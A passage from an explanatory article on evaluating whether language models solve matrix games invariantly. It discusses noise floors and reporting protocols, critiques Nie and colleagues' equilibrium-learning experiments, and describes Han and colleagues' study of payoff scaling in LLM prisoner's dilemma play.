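| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
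| Spread over the two row orders | 0 to 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The two models have almost the same reward difference, although one plays as badly as possible and the other almost perfectly. A strategy distance gives a large error for both. Distinguishing them requires the reward itself alongside a strategy distance.

### The noise floor

An invariance error is hard to interpret without the noise floor, which is the difference between a model's repeated answers to the same game. For example, if a model picks one of two pure strategies with equal probability whatever the prompt, its average strategy distance after any change to the game is 1, half the maximum. But the average is also 1 when the researcher repeats the original game, so the change had no effect.

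Sampling noise can be large even for a flawless player. If a player chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin and makes 40 moves in each of two versions of a game, the strategy distance between the two sets of frequencies will average about 0.18. Foster simulated players who choose with exactly the equilibrium probabilities and found an average error of 1.9 percentage points with 360 moves in each condition, and 1.0 with 1,440. Errors smaller than these are not evidence of a departure from equilibrium.

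Subtracting the floor from an L1 distance is only a rough correction, because absolute values don't add up neatly. Squared distances do. If X is an answer to the original game and Y an answer to the changed one, with any reordering undone, then on average

‖X − Y‖² = ‖mean X − mean Y‖² + variance of X + variance of Y

where the variance is an answer's average squared distance from its own mean. Two independent answers to the same version differ, on average, by twice that version's variance. So a researcher can ask each version repeatedly, take the average squared distance within each, and subtract the mean of the two from the distance between versions. This leaves the squared distance between the model's average answers.

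*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) suggests running an evaluation at least about ten times on fixed inputs to establish a noise floor. Nie and colleagues sample replies in their evaluations but report no noise floor for their invariance tests, so some of the error they attribute to reordering and rescaling may be sampling noise.

The noise floor also has to be in the same unit as the error. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required a correct call to a software tool. They ran every task ten times at temperature zero, and at most 2.7% of tasks ever changed outcome. They then made harmless changes to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces, and report 11 to 58 times as much variation from these as from repetition. But this compares the variation in individual task outcomes from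 prompt changes with the variation in a model's overall score from repetition, and individual outcomes nearly always vary more than an average of 150 of them.

One can calculate from the reported correlations and standard deviations what share of individual outcomes changed. For the larger of the two Llama models in the audit, the share is about 1% for both repetition and rewording. For the smaller one, it is about 0.1% for repetition and between 1% and 3.5% for rewording, so wording did affect that model's outcomes.

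Yang and colleagues recommend a second baseline, which measures how often a model's answers change after any edit. When they changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, compared with 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence instead. They conclude that the first figure is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. To make the comparison fair, they match the two edits by the share of the text changed.

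For games, the equivalent paraphrase baseline would reword the instructions and leave the payoffs alone. If doubling the payoffs affects the answers no more than rewording does, the model isn't especially sensitive to larger numbers. It still fails the invariance test, since a solver should ignore both changes. The noise floor helps to decide whether a model failed, and the paraphrase baseline then helps to explain why.

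A third comparison sets the other end of the scale. Schlesinger and colleagues shuffle the pairs and compare the output for each original input with the output for the changed version of a different input. If a model's answers to mismatched games are as close as its answers to matched ones, the closeness does not depend on the game.

### How the set-up can shrink or inflate an error

Scoring only the best of several replies can hide or exaggerate an effect of presentation. Suppose a model's reply is either perfect, with a reward of 1, or poor, with a reward of 0.6. It is perfect 80% of the time in the original game and 50% of the time after the change. With one reply per version, the average rewards are 0.92 and 0.80, a difference of 0.12. With the best of four, they are about 0.999 and 0.975, and the difference shrinks to 0.024. If a weaker model's reply is perfect 10% of the time before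 the change and 5% after it, taking the best of four increases the difference from 0.02 to about 0.06. Nie and colleagues report results for the first reply alone as well as best-of-four success rates, so readers can see this effect in their results.

Researchers also need a rule for unreadable replies. A model might return valid probabilities for all 100 original games but for only 60 of the changed ones. If those 60 answers match the originals perfectly and the researcher drops the other 40 games, the invariance error is zero. Dropping games distorts the result more when invalid replies cluster in particular games. Foster first gave the model Qwen3.8 a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply, which cut off 285 of 3,024 replies, nearly all of them in two of the three payoff conditions. Discarding those replies would have left fewer of the games where the model reasoned longest. Foster instead doubled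 the limit, and only 7 of 8,648 replies were then too long.

Other researchers assign a value to a failed reply. The audit by Chen and colleagues counts it as a wrong answer. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with rescaled payoffs. They gave a model up to three attempts at each move and recorded a defection if all three failed. This rule is clear, and it is known to bias results toward defection, but it could create a spurious effect of scale if unreadable replies became more common as the payoffs grew. Han and colleagues limit this risk by flagging any run in which more than 2% of the moves were recorded this way.

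Normalising the payoffs can undo the rescaling in a scaling test. Nie and colleagues generate tables of whole numbers, then multiply them by 2 and divide by the payoff range before putting them in the prompt. The worked example has a range of 5, so it becomes [[1.2, −0.4], [−0.8, 0.4]]. Doubling its original payoffs gives [[6, −2], [−4, 2]], with a range of 10, which normalises to the same table. If the researcher rescales before normalising, the two prompts are therefore identical and the test measures only the noise floor. The prompts contain different numbers if the researcher normalises first, but Nie and colleagues don't state which order they used.

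This kind of normalisation does not remove a shift. Adding 5 to the worked example and then normalising gives [[3.2, 1.6], [1.2, 2.4]]. A method that also subtracts the smallest payoff would remove it. Normalising is reasonable in a finished product because it is an easy way to guarantee the right behaviour, but that behaviour then comes from the code that prepares the prompt rather than from the model.

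Rounding causes a related problem. Multiplying the payoffs in the worked example by 0.001 and printing two decimal places turns every payoff into 0.00, which gives the model a game where every strategy is an equilibrium. Nie and colleagues prove that changing each payoff by at most δ changes the exploitability of fixed strategies by at most 2δ, so light rounding hardly affects how good an answer is. But the equilibrium itself can jump when a tiny change creates or breaks a tie, and a strategy distance will then count an error even if the model solved the printed game correctly.

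Averages can hide rare but serious failures. If 95 games have a reward difference of 0 and five have the maximum of 0.5, the average is 0.025, the same as if every game had a difference of 0.025. Averages have hidden failures of this kind in tests of chess programs. Averaging over different models can also hide errors. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, some models cooperated more as the payoffs grew and others less, so the average over all five models varied less than three of the five did individually.

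Even an invariant model can show a gap between its highest and lowest results by chance, so a nonzero gap does not by itself show an invariance error. If a player cooperates with probability one half and makes 400 moves at each of ten payoff scales, the gap between the scales with the highest and lowest cooperation rates will average nearly eight percentage points. To account for this, Han and colleagues shuffle the scale labels among whole games 2,000 times and recalculate the gap each time. If the real gap exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

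Testing only a narrow range of changes can miss a model's errors. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier tests in image recognition moved pictures by whole numbers of pixels and missed errors that appear when a picture moves by a fraction of a pixel. The results of fractional tests depended heavily on how researchers normalised the error. A payoff test that only adds 10 or multiplies by 2 could miss errors in a similar way, because whole-number payoffs stay whole. Han and colleagues multiplied payoffs by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Behaviour changed most near the low end, where the payoffs become fractions, so a test using only factors above 1 would have found much less.

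If a model fails after a very large change to the payoffs, the cause may be its arithmetic more than its grasp of games. Adding a million to every payoff, for example, leaves the game the same but makes the model compare seven-digit numbers that may differ only in the last digit. Reporting the error separately for each size of change keeps these failures from being mixed with failures on smaller changes.

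### A reporting protocol

No single source sets out a full protocol for matrix games. The following one is a synthesis of the precautions above.

1. Before the test, fix the source of the games, the changes, the range of shifts and factors, and the measures. Include factors below 1 and constants that are not whole numbers. Publish one original prompt and its changed version exactly as the model receives them, which settles any doubt about normalising and rounding.
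2. Ask each version at least ten times, in separate conversations and with the same settings. If the model returns moves instead of probabilities, ask far more often. Score every reply, and report any best-of-several figure separately.
3. Give the share of usable replies for the original and the changed games. Calculate the error once for the pairs with two usable replies, and once with every failed pair at the maximum error.
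4. Report the average reward, the absolute reward difference and the strategy distance for each player. Keep row reorderings, column reorderings, shifts and scalings apart. In games with several equilibria, give the reward difference more weight.
5. Put the noise floor next to each error, in the same unit and from the same number of replies. Add the error for a harmless rewording and the distance between mismatched games.
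6. Show the median, the 95th percentile and the worst case along with the average. To calculate a margin of error, resample whole games, since replies to the same game are not independent.
7. Include a negative control, a change that should alter the answer.

Suppose that a model's average strategy distance for the row player is 0.30 after the rows are reordered, the noise floor is 0.25, and the distance between mismatched games is 0.90. Most of the 0.30 is then sampling noise, and the much larger distance between mismatched games shows that the answers depend on the game. If the noise floor were 0.05, the 0.30 would be mostly an effect of row order.

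## The case that small errors show learned computation

In May 2026, Nie and colleagues published the fullest argument so far that a language model can learn to compute equilibria. Small invariance errors are part of their evidence. They trained a model on very small games. Before training, it could recite the solutions of famous games but rarely solved new ones. Afterward, it solved many larger games, ignored irrelevant actions, and gave answers of similar quality when a game's actions were reordered or its payoffs rescaled. A model that had only learned which position to favor, or which answer goes with which numbers, should not be able to do all of this.

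### Reciting an equilibrium and finding one

The gap between famous and unfamiliar games had appeared two years earlier. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) asked the open model Mistral v0.3 for the equilibrium of matching pennies, and it correctly answered half heads and half tails. But over 1,000 games it chose heads 77.9% of the time, and 81.6% when Silva told it to play the equilibrium. It did better when it could write a short program to choose, because the program picked heads or tails with equal probability.

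Silva then changed one payoff so that if both players chose heads, the opponent would gain 7 points instead of 1, while the model would still lose 1. The model should now have played heads one time in five, which would make the opponent indifferent between heads and tails. Instead, the model wrote the same even-odds program as before. In a version of rock, paper, scissors where paper wins 2 points from rock, the equilibrium strategy is to play scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, but the model again mixed all three equally. Silva prints only one program for each changed game, so these examples show that the model can make this error but not how often it does.

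Later models can often work out the right mix. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), models derive the correct strategy for an uneven version of matching pennies but then fail to play it. Nie and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for the probabilities directly. Their model, Qwen3.5-9B, still showed the gap between textbook and unfamiliar games described in the first section, and solved only 2% of anonymous 5×5 games.

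The set-up may explain part of that gap. Qwen, the model's developer, says the model writes out its reasoning before answering by default, but Nie and colleagues ask for the probabilities alone. Finding a 5×5 equilibrium can require solving several equations at once, which few people could do without paper. Nie and colleagues report only 4% success on 12×12 games with a prompt that invited written working, but those games are much harder than 5×5 ones.

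The gap also does not appear in all language models. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generates new two-player zero-sum betting games, so a model is very unlikely to have seen their solutions. On 27 games that could be solved exactly, five leading models broke even against an equilibrium opponent, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose an action as good as any available in 99.1% of its decisions.

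Breaking even is an easier task than the one Nie and colleagues set. Against an equilibrium opponent, every action the equilibrium uses earns the same, so a player can break even without mixing correctly. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the models typically don't randomize as the equilibrium does. But the leading models clearly do more than recite famous solutions, so the study by Nie and colleagues is mainly useful for understanding how a smaller model acquires the skill.

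### Two ways to train on small games

Nie and colleagues kept the model's original weights fixed and trained low-rank adapters, small sets of extra numbers that modify its calculations. The adapters contain about 58 million numbers, equal to 0.65% of the model's 9 billion. The training games were 2×2 and 3×3 tables of random whole numbers from −9 to 9, which a program then normalized. There are 19⁹ such 3×3 tables, or about 320 billion, so the model could not have memorized more than a tiny fraction of them.

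The first method is supervised fine-tuning on equilibria from a conventional solver. The training data contain only the solver's answers, so the model has to learn for itself how to calculate the probabilities from the payoffs.

In the second method, which Nie and colleagues call VERGE, the model writes eight replies to each game, and a program scores them by their exploitability. Training then makes the better replies more likely and the worse ones less likely. The method uses no solver and never shows the model a correct answer.

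Nie and colleagues prove that a simple version of the more obvious reward, winning, teaches the model nothing. Each reply contains a strategy for both players. If the row player's strategy wins r, the column player's loses r, so the same reply earns a reward of r in one role and −r in the other. When training scores both roles together, the two rewards cancel exactly, so training makes the reply neither more nor less likely. Exploitability avoids this problem because it gives the pair of strategies a single score, which improves as either player's strategy gets harder to exploit.

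### From 3×3 to 5×5 and beyond

After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 61% of anonymous 5×5 games, up from 2%, although it had never trained on a table larger than 3×3. A game counted as solved if the best of four replies earned a reward above 0.90. Reward training averaged 37%, with large differences between runs with different random seeds.

Taking the best of four replies raises these figures but cannot explain the improvement. The chance that at least one of four replies succeeds is at most four times the chance that a single reply does. A 61% success rate therefore means that at least 15% of single replies succeeded, while the untrained model's single-reply rate was at most 2%. Nie and colleagues also scored the first reply alone and conclude that the improvement doesn't depend solely on choosing the best one.

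Success falls quickly as the games grow. The supervised model solved 32% of 7×7 games, 16% of 8×8 games in one test, and about 1% of 12×12 games. A variant with larger adapters shows the decline more fully:

| Size of game | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | 6×6 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games solved | 100% | 98% | 80% | 62% | 42% | 26% |

A standard solver would find an equilibrium at all of these sizes, so the decline suggests that the model learned either an approximate method that loses accuracy as games grow or a collection of rules that work best on small tables. Nie and colleagues claim only that the model computes approximately, which is consistent with the decline.

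Nie and colleagues also tested payoffs drawn from a bell curve. In a first trial on 30 games of size 8×8, the reward-trained model solved 83% and the supervised model 50%. They then repeated the test with 100 games and three seeds. The reward-trained model averaged 36%, with a spread of 29 percentage points between seeds, and the supervised model averaged 49%, with a spread of 2 points. At 10×10, the reward-trained model averaged 28% and the supervised model 44%, although an even mix of actions solves nearly half of such games. Nie and colleagues therefore describe reward training as a "high-variance mechanism probe" and don't claim that it beats supervised training.

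Transfer to new games also isn't enough to show what a model has learned. Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, fine-tuned 49 small models on the equilibria of 15 kinds of game, one kind at a time. They randomized the names and order of the actions so the models couldn't rely on them. The pair of games accounted for 77% of the variation in how much training on one helped with the other, while the choice of model accounted for 3%. Two properties reliably predicted transfer to an unfamiliar kind of game: how evenly its equilibrium mixes actions, and how much a player's best response depends on the opponent. The other descriptions they tested, including the raw payoffs, did not.

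In both the prisoner's dilemma and a game called Harmony, each player has one action that is best whatever the opponent does. A model that had learned to look for such an action should do well at either game after training on the other, but Caiata and colleagues found no meaningful transfer between them. The best action is selfish in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperative in Harmony, so the models seem to have learned to prefer one type of action without learning why it was best.

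This objection is weaker against Nie and colleagues, because they trained their model on random tables covering many kinds of game, and a fixed preference for one type of action would fail on many of them. Their model also had to give a probability for every action, whereas the models in the other study learned from single moves. Still, a success rate does not show which features of the payoffs the model uses. The invariance and padding tests are meant to narrow this down.

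Small errors may also partly reflect computation that a model could do before it was fine-tuned on games. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models that they had not trained on games. They fitted a simple formula that estimates the equilibrium of a random 2×2 zero-sum game from a model's internal activity, and its estimates were more accurate than the model's stated answers. The same kind of formula did little better than chance when given only the payoffs, so the models must have done some of the calculation themselves. Fine-tuning may therefore partly teach a model to report what it can already work out. This would support the claim that the model computes, but would mean that it learned less of the computation from fine-tuning.

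### The invariance results

Nie and colleagues ran their invariance tests to rule out rules based on position. They report the following average reward differences:

| Change to the game | Mean reward difference | Equivalent change in exploitability, as a share of the payoff range |
|---|---|---|
| Random reordering of rows and columns | 0.019 to 0.054 | 3.8% to 10.8% |
| Random payoff shifts and positive scaling | 0.029 to 0.044 | 5.8% to 8.8% |

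Nie and colleagues call the differences for reordering "near-zero" and conclude that the model approximately respects the symmetries "that any game-solving algorithm must respect".

The argument is most convincing when the model also earns high rewards. Suppose a new game has a single equilibrium with very unequal probabilities, and the model scores well both before and after the rows change places. It usually cannot do this by repeating the same list of probabilities, since the good actions are now in different positions. It must have moved the probabilities with the actions, and because the game is new, it must have used the payoffs to do so. A model that associates particular numbers with particular answers should also struggle after every payoff changes. If a model still scores well, it has probably used the relations between the payoffs.

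But high rewards alone can keep the error small, as the previous section explained. If the average reward were 0.95 in both versions, an error of 0.054 would be more than half the largest possible error. Nie and colleagues do not give the average rewards for the games in these tests, so readers can't make this comparison.

The differences also look larger when compared with the threshold for success. A game counts as solved if the reward is above 0.90, so a difference of 0.054 is more than half of the 0.10 margin between that threshold and a perfect reward of 1. If an answer scores 0.94 in the original game and loses 0.054 after a reordering, its score falls to 0.886 and the game no longer counts as solved. If 0.054 is an average of absolute differences, the reward could have changed by 0.10 or more in as many as 54% of the games. For 0.019, the lower end of the range, the maximum is 19%.

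Nie and colleagues don't say how many games are behind each figure or what the ends of each range represent. The ends could come from the two training methods, from different sizes of game or from different runs. These details affect the interpretation, since a difference of 0.019 is unsurprising on 2×2 games, where the trained model is nearly perfect, but on 7×7 games, where it usually fails, it could mean that the model plays about equally badly in both versions.

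There are no results for the untrained model either, so we can't tell whether training reduced the error. As the previous section showed, a model that gives the same answer to every game has a reward difference of zero under payoff shifts and scaling, so the untrained model could have had a smaller error than the trained one. A reward difference can also miss a complete change of strategy.

The missing noise floor, meaning how much the model's answers differ when the same question is asked twice, could make the results more favorable to the model. The errors for reordering and rescaling are similar in size, as they would be if both were mostly sampling noise, although a general sensitivity to how the table is written would also fit. If the noise floor were about 0.04, the model would be closer to true invariance than Nie and colleagues claim.

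The scaling test measures only noise if Nie and colleagues normalised the payoffs after rescaling them. If they normalised first, the test is harder than it looks, because all the training tables had a payoff range of 2 and the rescaled tables would have had other ranges. They report one combined range of results for shifts and scalings, so the effect of scaling can't be separated from the effect of shifting.

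The training data create a different complication for reordering. Nie and colleagues drew every payoff independently from the same set of numbers, so each reordering of a table was as likely to appear in training as the original. Any model that learns to solve such games well will therefore be roughly equivariant, whatever method it uses. A supporter of the computational reading could reply that this is how a model would learn to compute, since random tables give it no reason to prefer one position to another. That is a fair reply, but if equivariance follows from good performance, it can't show which method the model uses.

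The claim about "any" game-solving algorithm is also too strong, because changing the units of the payoffs can affect whether an algorithm finds an equilibrium, even though the equilibria stay the same. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) tested R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego-playing program DeepNash, on 180 random zero-sum games. With a fixed step size, R-NaD failed to settle on an equilibrium in about half of them, because large payoffs made its updates too large. It solved all 180 once the step size was adjusted to each game's payoff range.

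### Small games hidden in large tables

Nie and colleagues describe a padding experiment as causal evidence. They take a 3×3 game and add nine rows and nine columns that no sensible player would use, which produces a 12×12 table with the same solution. A 2×2 version, built on the example from the earlier sections, shows how this works:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
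| Row 2 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Row 3 | −3 | −4 | −5 |

Every payoff in row 3 is lower than any payoff in the original game. The row player does better with row 1 or row 2 whatever the opponent does, so row 3 is dominated and the row player should never choose it. The column player wants the row player's payoff to be low, so column 3 would be attractive if the row player might choose row 3. Once the column player rules out row 3, column 3 is worse than either of the other columns. Removing row 3 and column 3 leaves the original game, with its equilibrium of (3/7, 4/7) and (2/7, 5/7), and each player gives the added action a probability of zero.

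As a control, Nie and colleagues put the same 3×3 game in the top-left corner of a 12×12 table and filled the rest with random payoffs. These extra actions are not dominated in general, so the solution changes. They also tested ordinary random 12×12 games, which they call dense. The following results come from one training run of each kind, with 50 games per condition:

| Game | Untrained | Supervised | Reward-trained |
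|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 12×12 | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| 3×3 with random padding to 12×12 | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| 3×3 with dominated padding to 12×12 | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 3×3 with dominated padding to 20×20 | 0% | 98% | 76% |

Over three supervised runs, the model solved 95% of the games with dominated padding and 1% of the dense ones. Even at 20×20, it solved 97% of the games with dominated padding.

This is an impressive result for a model trained only on tables with two or three actions per player. It had to read 144 payoffs, find the few that mattered and return two lists of 12 probabilities with zeros in the right places. The length of the table can't explain its failure on dense games, since the padded tables are just as large. The untrained model failed on the padded games, so the skill, or at least the ability to use it in this format, came from the training.

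Nie and colleagues argue that a model which merely recognized a familiar block of payoffs should also succeed with random padding, but the score depends on the whole table. A model that always solved the top-left corner and ignored everything else would do badly with random padding and well with dominated padding, if the original game is in the corner there too. This matches their results, although the model's success on 61% of dense 5×5 games makes this explanation less likely. Shuffling the rows and columns of the padded tables would test it directly by scattering the three useful actions among the others. This would combine the padding and permutation tests, and a model that recognizes dominated actions should still pass.

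Padding also makes the threshold for success easier to reach. The reward depends on exploitability divided by the payoff range, and the added actions widen that range. In the original 2×2 example, mixing evenly earns a reward of 0.90, which just misses the threshold. In the padded table, the same strategies are no less exploitable, but the range doubles to 10 and the reward rises to 0.95, so the player passes without having found the right mix. The effect on the 95% figure depends on how far the padding lay outside the original payoffs. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that the model discards dominated actions than that it solves the remaining 3×3 game, although the model is good at 3×3 games on their own.

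A rule based on the size of the payoffs might also discard these actions, since the added rows contain only very low payoffs and the added columns mostly contain very high ones. A harder version could add rows that are dominated by only a small margin and have payoffs in the normal range, so that a player would have to compare the rows entry by entry.

### Why the model fails on dense 12×12 games

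The supervised model returned readable answers to 99% of the 12×12 games, so its 1% success rate there comes mostly from failing to find good strategies. After fine-tuning on larger games (3×3, 4×4 and 5×5), the model solved 62% of 7×7 games, up from 32%, but it returned no readable answers to the 12×12 games.

Nie and colleagues then trained the model to write out its working before answering, using games from 2×2 to 5×5. This mostly fixed the format, and 93% of the 12×12 answers were readable, but the model still solved only 4% of the games. They conclude that choosing good probabilities and writing a valid list of them are separate abilities, and that a model can gain one while losing the other.

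These failures support the computational reading in one respect. The trained model fails on dense 12×12 games, and its success drops as the player must weigh more actions against one another. A general trick for scoring well without regard to the game should work on those games too. The failures also limit the claim, because whatever the model learned on 2×2 and 3×3 games is far from a method that works at any size.

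### A smooth score and a solver that jumps

Nie and colleagues use a theorem to explain why reward training can transfer to new payoffs. It is the 2δ limit that the previous section applied to rounding, and its proof is short. Suppose that two tables A and B differ by at most δ in every cell, and that the players' strategies stay the same. Each entry of Aq is a weighted average of the payoffs in a row, so replacing A with B changes it by at most δ. The largest entry therefore also changes by at most δ, and so does the smallest entry of pᵀA. Exploitability is the difference between the two, which gives

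|exploitability in A − exploitability in B| ≤ 2δ

The formula doesn't include the size of the table. A strategy that is nearly unexploitable in one game remains so in every game with similar payoffs.

Some solvers' answers can change sharply when the payoffs change only slightly. Nie and colleagues multiply the payoffs of matching pennies by a small positive number ε. However small ε is, the only equilibrium is for both players to mix evenly between heads and tails. At ε = 0, all payoffs are zero and every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Many solvers then return a pure strategy, such as always heads, so an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can move half of each player's probability from one action to the other.

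That example cannot arise in their training data, because normalising turns every version with a positive ε back into the same table. But near-ties can cause the same jump. In the earlier example with rows (−2, 1) and (−2, 0.99), the solver puts 4/7 of the probability on the first of these rows and none on the second. If 0.99 becomes 1.01, nearly all of that probability moves to the second row, even though the old strategies are still almost unexploitable. A model that learns from solver answers has to reproduce such jumps, while one that learns from exploitability can ignore them.

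Solver answers can also be partly arbitrary when a game has several equilibria. Leal's 180 random games all had many. In the games where both R-NaD and a popular alternative, CFR⁺, converged, R-NaD always reached the equilibrium with the most even mix, while CFR⁺ reached a less even one 94% of the time. A model trained on one solver's answers may therefore learn that solver's tendency toward certain equilibria along with the game.

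The theorem is correct, but it gives little evidence of what the model learned. It describes how the score behaves when the strategies are fixed, and doesn't show that training will find good strategies or that the model will apply them to new games. It also doesn't explain invariance to a payoff shift. If a researcher adds 10 to every payoff, the theorem only limits the change in exploitability to at most 20, whereas the algebra in the earlier sections shows that exploitability doesn't change.

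Supervised training also did better than reward training, even though reward training has the smoother signal and the supervised answers jump. It scored 61% on 5×5 games, against 37% for reward training, and varied much less between seeds. Nie and colleagues attribute part of the difference to unreadable answers. In one test on 20×20 games where most payoffs were zero, 70% of the supervised model's answers were readable, compared with 2.5% of the reward-trained model's. They say the theorem explains why reward training *can* transfer, and they present the method as a diagnostic tool, not a replacement for supervised training.

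### How much of the case rests on invariance

Most of the evidence for learned computation comes from the transfer and padding results. The improvement from 2% to 61% on games of a new size is hard to explain by recall, and the padding results show that the model can ignore dominated actions in tables far larger than any it trained on. Nie and colleagues' case would be almost as strong without the invariance tests. Those tests alone would give readers little reason to believe that the model solves games at all, since a model can show small reward differences without solving them.

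The invariance results still make some simple explanations less likely. A model that scored well only when the good actions came first would probably have shown larger errors. But the tests don't distinguish between an approximate solver and a set of rules that treats all positions in the list of actions alike, such as ignoring rows with low payoffs and mixing evenly among the rest. Nie and colleagues' phrase "genuine algorithmic behavior" is reasonable if it means that the model uses the payoffs consistently, but the tests don't identify an algorithm.

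Most of the experiments use one 9-billion-parameter model with adapters, zero-sum games and between 30 and 150 test games, and the paper presents its conclusions as results about this testbed only. It provides the code and the game generators but not the trained models, so anyone who wants to measure the noise floor or shuffle the padded tables has to train a model first. One supervised run takes about four hours on a single A800 GPU.

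## What rescaled payoffs do to the choices of language models

Most language models have had no special training on payoff tables, and rescaling the payoffs can change their choices a great deal. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which leaves the game unchanged, and found that one model cooperated 27% of the time at one scale and 91% at another. They first posted the study in January 2026 and have since revised it.

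### Ten thousand games

The prompt presents the prisoner's dilemma as a police interrogation. It lists penalties, which the model has to keep as low as possible, and calls the two actions Option A and Option B. At the base scale, the model's own penalties are:

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses A | 6 | 0 |
| Model chooses B | 10 | 2 |

Option A is defection, because it brings a lower penalty whatever the other player does. Option B is cooperation, because two players who both choose it get a penalty of 2 each, compared with 6 each if both choose A.

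Two copies of the same model play ten rounds. Both know when the game will end, and both see all earlier moves. Each copy gets a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish.", and doesn't know the other's. Han and colleagues used five commercial models, five languages, all four pairings of personas and ten payoff scales: 0.01, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 moves. Each move took about two output tokens, too few for any written reasoning.

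*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) was an earlier, smaller study by much the same team. It used three older models, two languages and scales of 0.1, 1 and 10. The paper treats the numbers as payoffs, so higher is better. In its base table, Option B would then be better whatever the other player does, yet the paper calls Option A defection. The revised study removes this contradiction by treating the same numbers as penalties.

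### Why the predicted effect is zero

At the base scale, defecting saves the model 4 penalty points against a defector and 2 against a cooperator. Rescaling multiplies these savings and the total penalty over ten rounds by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which of any two plans has the lower total penalty.

In theory, both players should defect in all ten rounds. Cooperating in the last round can't earn anything later, so both defect there. That removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. All five models cooperate much more than this, but the test still works, because a player who always cooperates, or who copies the other's last move, would also behave identically at every scale.

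Han and colleagues point out that this kind of research can rarely predict exactly zero change. If a new persona or story changes a model's choices, nobody can say how large the change should have been.

The prediction depends on two stated assumptions: the player cares only about the penalties, and its choices don't depend on how the numbers are written. The first fails for a player who takes one round at a time and values cooperation itself as much as avoiding 3 penalty points. At the base scale, cooperating adds 2 points to this player's penalty if the other player cooperates and 4 if the other defects, so it cooperates only with a cooperator. At a scale of 0.1, cooperating adds only 0.2 or 0.4 points, so the player always cooperates. At a scale of 10, it adds 20 or 40, so the player always defects. This player fails the test even though its preferences are consistent. But such a player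 should cooperate less as the scale grows, and the two models that changed most did roughly the opposite.

### How far the choices moved

The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales, and the scale at which each occurred. Ranges are in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the rates at each scale, with the scales split at 1.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range | Range from 0.01 to 1 | Range from 1 to 1,000 |
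|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% (at 0.25) | 45.2% (at 1) | 8.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 39.9% (at 100) | 49.4% (at 0.1) | 9.5 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% (at 1,000) | 87.2% (at 0.25) | 19.0 | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% (at 0.01) | 68.0% (at 5) | 24.3 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% (at 0.01) | 91.0% (at 2) | 63.6 | 54.1 | 25.6 |

A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a range of 7.2 points. Han and colleagues report it separately because Google offers it only as a preview, so other researchers may not be able to test the same version.

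Even a player that ignores the scale will have a positive range by chance, and a confidence interval around that range can't rule chance out because it will practically never include zero. Han and colleagues therefore use the shuffling test described earlier, which compares each real range with the ranges that appear when scale labels are assigned at random. They shuffle whole games because the 20 moves in a game depend on one another, so shuffling single moves would underestimate the ranges that chance can produce.

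About four of the 2,000 shuffles gave Claude a range as large as its real one, and none did for the other four models. Scale therefore affected all five models, but the effects may be smaller than the ranges in the table. Judging from the intervals around Claude's ten rates, chance alone would give it a range of four or five points, so chance may account for a good part of its 8.1 points, though it can't account for much of Grok's 63.6.

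Han and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite a second time at four of the scales. Its rates differed from the first run by 0.2 to 3.8 points, which gives a rough estimate of how much that model's results vary between runs. All of its replies in the main experiment were readable, so its range of 19 points can't come from the rule that records failed replies as defections.

Much of the effect already appears on the first move, when the model has seen only the instructions and the penalties. Grok's cooperation on that move varied by 76 points across the scales, Gemini's by 37 and Claude's by 18, but Qwen's by only 5. All five models tended to repeat their own previous move, so an effect on the first move can last for the rest of the game.

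For the five language models together, the share of games that most resembled constant defection fell from 44% at the smallest payoff scale to 28% at the largest, mainly because of GPT and Grok. If the models had chosen more carefully when more was at stake, they would probably have defected more, because defecting always lowers a player's own penalty in the current round. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated population whose members copy more successful players, and copy them more reliably when the payoff differences are larger. The share of that population who always defect rises from 27% at the smallest scale to practically 100% at a scale of 100.

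### Small numbers and particular numbers

All five models' choices varied more between payoff scales of 0.01 and 1 than between 1 and 1,000, even though the upper range is wider and includes one more scale. Changing a penalty from 0.02 to 2 usually affects a model's choices more than changing it from 2 to 2,000.

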